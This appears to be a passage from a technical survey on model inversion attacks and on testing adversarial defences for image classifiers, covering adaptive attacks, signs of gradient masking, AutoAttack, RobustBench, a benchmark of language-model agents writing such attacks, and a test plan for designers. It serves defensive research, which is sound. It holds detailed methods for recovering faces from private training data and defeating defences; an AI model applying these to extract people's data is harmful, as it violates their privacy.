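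The PPA result is harder to interpret because SSIM compares images pixel by pixel or patch by patch, so a good likeness of the right person in a different pose can score badly. Dibbo and colleagues also followed the published attack except for using a newer generator, and did not adapt it to sparse layers.

### What adaptive attacks recover

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, show how much a fixed attack can miss. They kept PPA's generator and changed only its loss and learning rate, raising the latter tenfold. One of their losses is cross-entropy with a target of about 1.05 for the right class instead of 1. The gradient with respect to that class's score is the predicted probability minus the target. With a target of 1, the gradient vanishes as the probability approaches 1, but with a target of 1.05 it levels off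 at −0.05, so the search can continue.

Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognises as the right person. On FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs, it changed as follows:

| Network | Standard PPA | Best of standard and adapted PPA |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |

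NegLS makes the network overconfident to disrupt the attacker's gradients. Trap-MID plants hidden trigger patterns that lead the attacker's search away from real faces. TL-DMI starts from a public network and trains only its later layers on the private data. NegLS's designers had tried a higher learning rate and a cross-entropy loss, but not both together. All three defences still leak less than the undefended network under the same attacks, although Trap-MID's advantage is now small. On CelebA, another face dataset, NegLS's figure rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

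Smith and colleagues tested nine defences, an undefended network and three networks with other kinds of training. They did not test sparse coding, so the evidence for SCA's result against PPA still comes from the original test. They also did not test the defence in *Rank Matters* (2024), which compresses features into fewer dimensions and adds an activation function to make gradients vanish. That activation function is a natural target for the same kind of adaptive attack.

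### Does removing information protect the training data?

SCA's rationale is that even a perfect attacker could recover only an image that lacks the detail SCA discards. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, challenges the broader idea that leakage comes from how much a network retains about its training images. Breuer also co-wrote the sparse-coding paper. Torp and colleagues discuss SCA's rationale, but SCA is not one of the seven defences they test.

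Their most relevant experiment deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training photograph before training. The network still reached 91.0% accuracy, and PPA reconstructed the right person 59.2% of the time. For an undefended network whose training was stopped early, at 91.7% accuracy, the reconstruction rate was 63.4%. PPA's generator can fill in the missing parts of a face if the remaining pixels are enough to identify the person. A sparse layer that removes fine detail but keeps identity could fail in the same way.

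Another experiment gave the training photographs random labels. The network memorised 99.6% of them, but PPA could not reconstruct recognisable people, so memorising is not enough for PPA to succeed. PPA looks for what the images in a class have in common, and with random labels they have nothing in common, so its failure doesn't show that the photographs are safe. An attack on individual photographs might do better.

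Torp and colleagues also measured the dependence between images and features with HSIC, a standard statistical score. Most successful defences barely changed it. They altered one defence to lower HSIC in the first three of four blocks, from about 74 to between 1 and 9. Leakage rose slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%. However, HSIC in the fourth block stayed at 72, even though that block computes its output from the third and so cannot contain more information about the image than the third does. The experiment therefore shows that HSIC is a poor measure of information, but it is weaker evidence on whether removing information would help.

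### Privacy against robustness

Torp and colleagues attribute leakage to the kind of features a network uses. Robust features are patterns that people can see, such as the shape of a nose. Non-robust features also predict the class, but people cannot see them and tiny perturbations can change them. An attacker can reconstruct little of a face from a network that relies on non-robust features, but such a network is easy to fool.

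Mejia and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2019. Their adversarially trained network took 1,136 steps to classify the grey image as a bird, instead of three, but the reconstructions were much more recognisable. *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (Zhang, 2022) cites a finding that adversarial training makes it easier to tell whether a particular image was in the training set.

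Torp and colleagues predicted leakage from clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, with an R² of about 0.95, across undefended networks and networks with three kinds of defence. However, the regression fitted four predictors to only 18 networks. It also used perturbation budgets of at most 0.0025, less than one brightness step, because all the defences had 0% accuracy at the usual 8/255.

They then ran an experiment to test the cause directly. Anti-adversarial training rewards a network for being easy to fool:

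$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L_\theta(x,y)+\lambda\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y')\Big],\qquad y'\ne y$$

The second term is small if a slight perturbation turns the image into an example of a wrong class y′. Five of ten networks, chosen at random, received this training, and PPA's success rate was 6.5% on these and 84% on the others. Smith and colleagues' adapted attacks did no better on such a network, with a success rate of 5.8%. This is strong evidence that non-robust features defeat PPA. A different attack might still extract the faces, since nothing drives a search towards a real face once it has quickly found invisible patterns that produce the desired output.

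The evidence from adversarial training itself is mixed. Under standard PPA, the most strongly trained network leaked 43.0%, about half the undefended network's 82.3%, which contradicts the trade-off. When Smith and colleagues scored the same reconstructions with an adversarially trained classifier, the ranking reversed, with 90.1% for the adversarially trained network and 46.3% for the undefended one. That classifier may favour targets with similar training. A third measure, the distance from a reconstruction to the nearest training photograph of the same person according to the face-recognition network FaceNet, gives the original ranking. Under the best attack, this distance was 0.712 for the undefended network and 0.829 for the adversarially trained one.

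Smith and colleagues found that robustness predicted leakage better after they adapted the attack and changed the classifier. On 32 networks held out from the regression, the pseudo-R² rose from 0.598 to 0.740. This supports a general tendency but doesn't show that every defence follows it. Sparse coding would be a useful test, because Dibbo and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar layers made networks more robust to adversarial examples. If SCA withstood both adaptive inversion and adaptive adversarial attacks, it would be a counterexample to the trade-off.

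## How should a new layer be tested, and what do the benchmarks measure?

A model's measured accuracy under attack stays high whether its defensive input layer has removed the adversarial examples or the attack has failed to find them. Testers need other evidence to tell which has happened.

### Five signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the gradient attack is working properly:

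1. A single-step attack beats an iterative one. PGD can correct its course at every step, so it should find at least as many adversarial examples as FGSM. If it finds fewer, it has probably got stuck at a poor local optimum.
2. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. The tests of LLE-DNN and thermometer encoding both showed a form of this sign, which should not occur because a white-box attacker can also run every black-box attack.
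3. An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so accuracy should fall to 0%.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. Random noise is a weak attack, so if 100,000 random perturbations include one that fools the classifier, PGD should have found one too.
5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate. Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so a larger budget can only add options.

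Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not catch every case, and automatic checks can miss cases too. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a system for automated robustness testing, in which one check caught 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. With only 12 cases, the true detection rate could be below two-thirds, and a new design may mask gradients in a way that none of the 12 did.

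### Two surveys of published defences

Athalye and colleagues surveyed the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They attacked each defence within the perturbation budget its designers had chosen, using 100 to 10,000 gradient steps. If the designers had tested on both MNIST and a harder dataset, the researchers used only the harder one.

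Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and Defense-GAN partly. The researchers used BPDA where non-differentiable operations had made the gradients fail, EOT where the cause was randomness, and reparameterisation where it was a long chain of computation. The attacks did not refute the claims made for the other two defences, which used adversarial training. One of these two claimed only 16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.015, where the method of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70%.

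The survey's advice is mostly about what a designer should publish. The designer should state the accuracy, the budget and the attacker's knowledge, so that an outsider can test the claim. Releasing code and a trained network also helps, but only four of the nine papers had released complete code. The designer should also finish the defence before running the last adaptive attack, much as a researcher keeps a test set aside until the model is final. If the defence changes afterwards, the designer should run a new attack.

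Adaptive attacks then became normal practice. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of new defences tested with them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether these tests were good enough, they picked 13 defences, each illustrating a different idea, from three leading conferences, and published the results for all 13. They read each defence's paper and code, wrote down guesses about why the original test might have failed, and tested those guesses before building a final attack. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of every defence to well below the published figure.

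The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that defeated some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Complex defences often depended on one or two components, and an attack aimed at those was easier to run and debug.

Another common fault was a loss function that did not measure whether the attack succeeded. Suppose a system rejects any image with a detector score above 0, and the attacker maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector score. An image with a loss of 10 and a detector score of 4 scores 6, but the system rejects it. An image with a loss of 5 and a detector score of −0.5 scores only 5.5, but the system accepts and misclassifies it. A perfect optimiser would choose the first image, so running the attack for longer would not help.

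Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences.

### AutoAttack

A fixed test is still useful as a minimum standard, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed one that needs no tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under all of them:

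- APGD with the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD with momentum. It starts with steps twice as large as the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and continues from the best image so far.
- APGD with a targeted loss tries to reach each of the nine wrong classes that scored highest on the original image.
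- FAB uses the gradients of the class scores to look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack uses 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The targeted loss is a variant of the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced because the cross-entropy gradient vanishes when a network is very confident. For the class scores z and the correct class y,

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

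where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are (10, 4, 1) and the first class is correct, the DLR is −6/9, or −0.67. Multiplying every score by 100 changes no prediction and leaves the DLR at −0.67, but in ordinary computer arithmetic it makes the cross-entropy gradient exactly zero. A designer could mask gradients in this way without adding any layer at all.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, the measured robust accuracy was lower than the model's original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

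A standard AutoAttack run can still overstate the robustness of a non-differentiable layer. If the layer rounds its input, the three gradient attacks receive gradients of zero and the result depends entirely on Square Attack. On an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network with a clean accuracy of 79.3%, FAB had no effect, the two APGD attacks reduced accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. All four together reduced it to 18.5%, far below the 52.4% that the designers had reported. But Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a similar network to 0.16% with an attack adapted to it. AutoAttack had shown that the defence was weaker than reported, but not how weak it was. Square Attack's greater success than the gradient attacks was a clear sign of gradient masking. A tester can improve the gradient attacks by running them with BPDA.

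Random layers hinder both the gradient attacks and Square Attack. They affect FAB most, because it stops at the boundary between two classes, where another random draw can easily restore the correct answer. Croce and Hein therefore use a modified version of AutoAttack for random defences. It leaves out FAB, averages 20 gradients at each step, and evaluates each square by its average effect over 20 runs. It lowered the reported accuracy of all nine random models they tested, seven of them by more than 10 points. Twenty draws may be too few for some layers, since DRIFT's accuracy was still falling between 10 and 20 draws.

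### Masking from arithmetic alone

Gradients can vanish even in undefended networks. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. For one, a ResNet-20 trained only on clearly blank and clearly filled bubbles, the first gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 images they tested.

They traced the cause to 32-bit arithmetic. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores is (p₁ − 1, p₂), where p₁ is the probability of the correct class and p₂ is the probability of the other class. For one image, the scores were 49.2 and −48.6, so p₂ should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest number the format stores at full precision, and the computer returned zero. It also rounded p₁ to exactly 1, so both entries of the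 gradient were zero. A similar-looking image had scores of 18.5 and −18.1. Its p₂ was about 10⁻¹⁶, which the computer could represent, so the gradient was not zero. An l-infinity attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it can work with numbers that small.

The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator, the difference between the two scores. The table gives ResNet-20's accuracy under APGD with each loss. One version of the network trained only on clear marks, and the other also on artificial borderline marks.

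| Budget | Clear marks, cross-entropy | Clear marks, score difference | Borderline marks added, cross-entropy | Borderline marks added, score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

Both cross-entropy columns show signs of masking. At 255/255 the attacker is allowed to turn a filled bubble into a blank one, yet the network trained on clear marks appears to get every image right. The other network appears to become more robust as the budget grows from 4/255 to 16/255.

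Masking does not prove that the network is fragile, though. The network trained on clear marks kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 under both losses, so it may be robust at that budget. The cross-entropy result alone could not have shown whether it was. If someone had put a rounding layer in front of the other network and tested only with cross-entropy, they might have credited the layer with robustness that came from rounding errors in the attack.

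### RobustBench

The RobustBench leaderboard relies on AutoAttack and excludes the kinds of classifier for which AutoAttack is least reliable. These are classifiers that have zero gradient with respect to the input, are random, or run an optimisation loop for each prediction. Rounding and thermometer encoding break the rule on gradients, BaRT and DRIFT are random, and Defense-GAN runs an optimisation loop. Their absence from the leaderboard is therefore not evidence of how robust they are.

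The maintainers of RobustBench argue that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and are hard to compare, and that a standard test is usually accurate enough for models that meet certain restrictions. They still accept adaptive results from outsiders, and *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, proposes flagging entries whose standard result may be unreliable.

Even an eligible model can get an inflated score. Boytsov and colleagues built a smooth front end that follows all the leaderboard's rules, but a simple transfer attack left it with much lower accuracy than AutoAttack's gradient attacks and Square Attack combined.

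The best CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard in July 2026 had 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 59.5% for the best model that Croce and Hein tested in 2020. Progress seems to have slowed, since the newest of the 98 robust models that Bunzel took from the leaderboard dates from 2024. For ImageNet, Bunzel counted 30 models at 4/255. The best of the eleven that Räber and colleagues tested had 70.7% accuracy under PGD, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is probably lower.

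### Language models as attackers

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models can carry out adaptive attacks. Some of these researchers had earlier said that such attacks could not be automated. The team searched about 612,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code, but most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course by Google.

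For each defence, the language model gets the source code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It has to return altered images within the budget, and succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its clean accuracy. Giving the model the paper as well did not help in early trials.

The researchers' agent works in four stages: it writes a program that runs the classifier, makes that program differentiable, attacks it with FGSM, and extends the attack to PGD. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. When it could run a classifier but not differentiate it, the cause was nearly always a non-differentiable component with no obvious substitute. For one defence, the agent invented a gradient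 from the sum of the pixels, which was nonzero but gave no useful direction.

The newest published scores come from the conference version of July 2025, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues:

| Attacker | Simplified defences | Real implementations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Language models have become much better at programming since then, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do. The scores are also poor evidence about the defences that survived. In the March version, no model defeated any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

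Each attempt in March cost between $0.51 and $3.74. At these prices, a layer gains little from being merely laborious to attack. An expert might need days to find a good stand-in for an unusual layer, but once an agent can find it, anyone can reuse the code on any number of images. Automation does less to reduce the computation an attack needs. The attack on k-winners-take-all would still need two million evaluations per image if an agent had written it. Limits on queries also apply to agents. Designers can use the same agents to attack their own layer before they publish it.

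### A test plan for a proposed layer

The designer of a new layer could go through these steps in order, and repeat them after any change to the layer:

1. **State the threat model.** Give the dataset, the norm and the budget. Specify whether the attacker knows the weights, the code, any key and the random draws, and whether the attacker can query the system. "At least 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against an attacker who knows everything except the random draws" is a claim that others can test.
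2. **Attack through several stand-ins.** Try the layer's own gradients if it has any, the identity, a smoothed version of the layer and a trained imitation, with the real layer in the forward pass each time. Also try gradients from a simpler version of the whole system. Use both cross-entropy and a loss based on score differences, and add steps until accuracy stops falling.
3. **Average over the randomness.** Increase the number of draws per step until accuracy stops falling. If the layer has only a few possible settings, compute the gradient for each and take the exact average. Score the finished images on fresh draws.
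4. **Run attacks that need no gradient through the layer.** These should include Square Attack with more than 5,000 queries, a label-only attack, and transfer from both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The estimate of the slope over a wide area that defeated k-winners-take-all is another option. If any of these beats the white-box attacks, look for a better stand-in.
5. **Remove the budget.** Accuracy should fall to 0%, and it should fall steadily as the budget grows towards that point. If it does not, the attack is faulty. Reaching 0% is only a minimum check, because an attack can succeed without a limit and still be weak at 8/255.
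6. **Take the worst result for each image.** If c_a(x) is 1 when the classifier gets image x right under attack a, and 0 otherwise, the robust accuracy over n images is

   $$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a c_a(x_i)$$

Two attacks that each leave 60% accuracy leave only 20% together if they succeed on different images. Testers should save the altered images and use a separate program to check their labels and the size of each change. They should also run the same attacks on an undefended network of the same architecture. If that network keeps much of its accuracy at a budget where such networks normally fail, the attack or the arithmetic is wrong. Testers should then compare an adversarially trained network without the layer to one trained with the layer in place against the strongest attack from the earlier steps. The layer is worth adding only if the combination does better than adversarial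 training alone, which neither thermometer encoding nor k-winners-take-all achieved.
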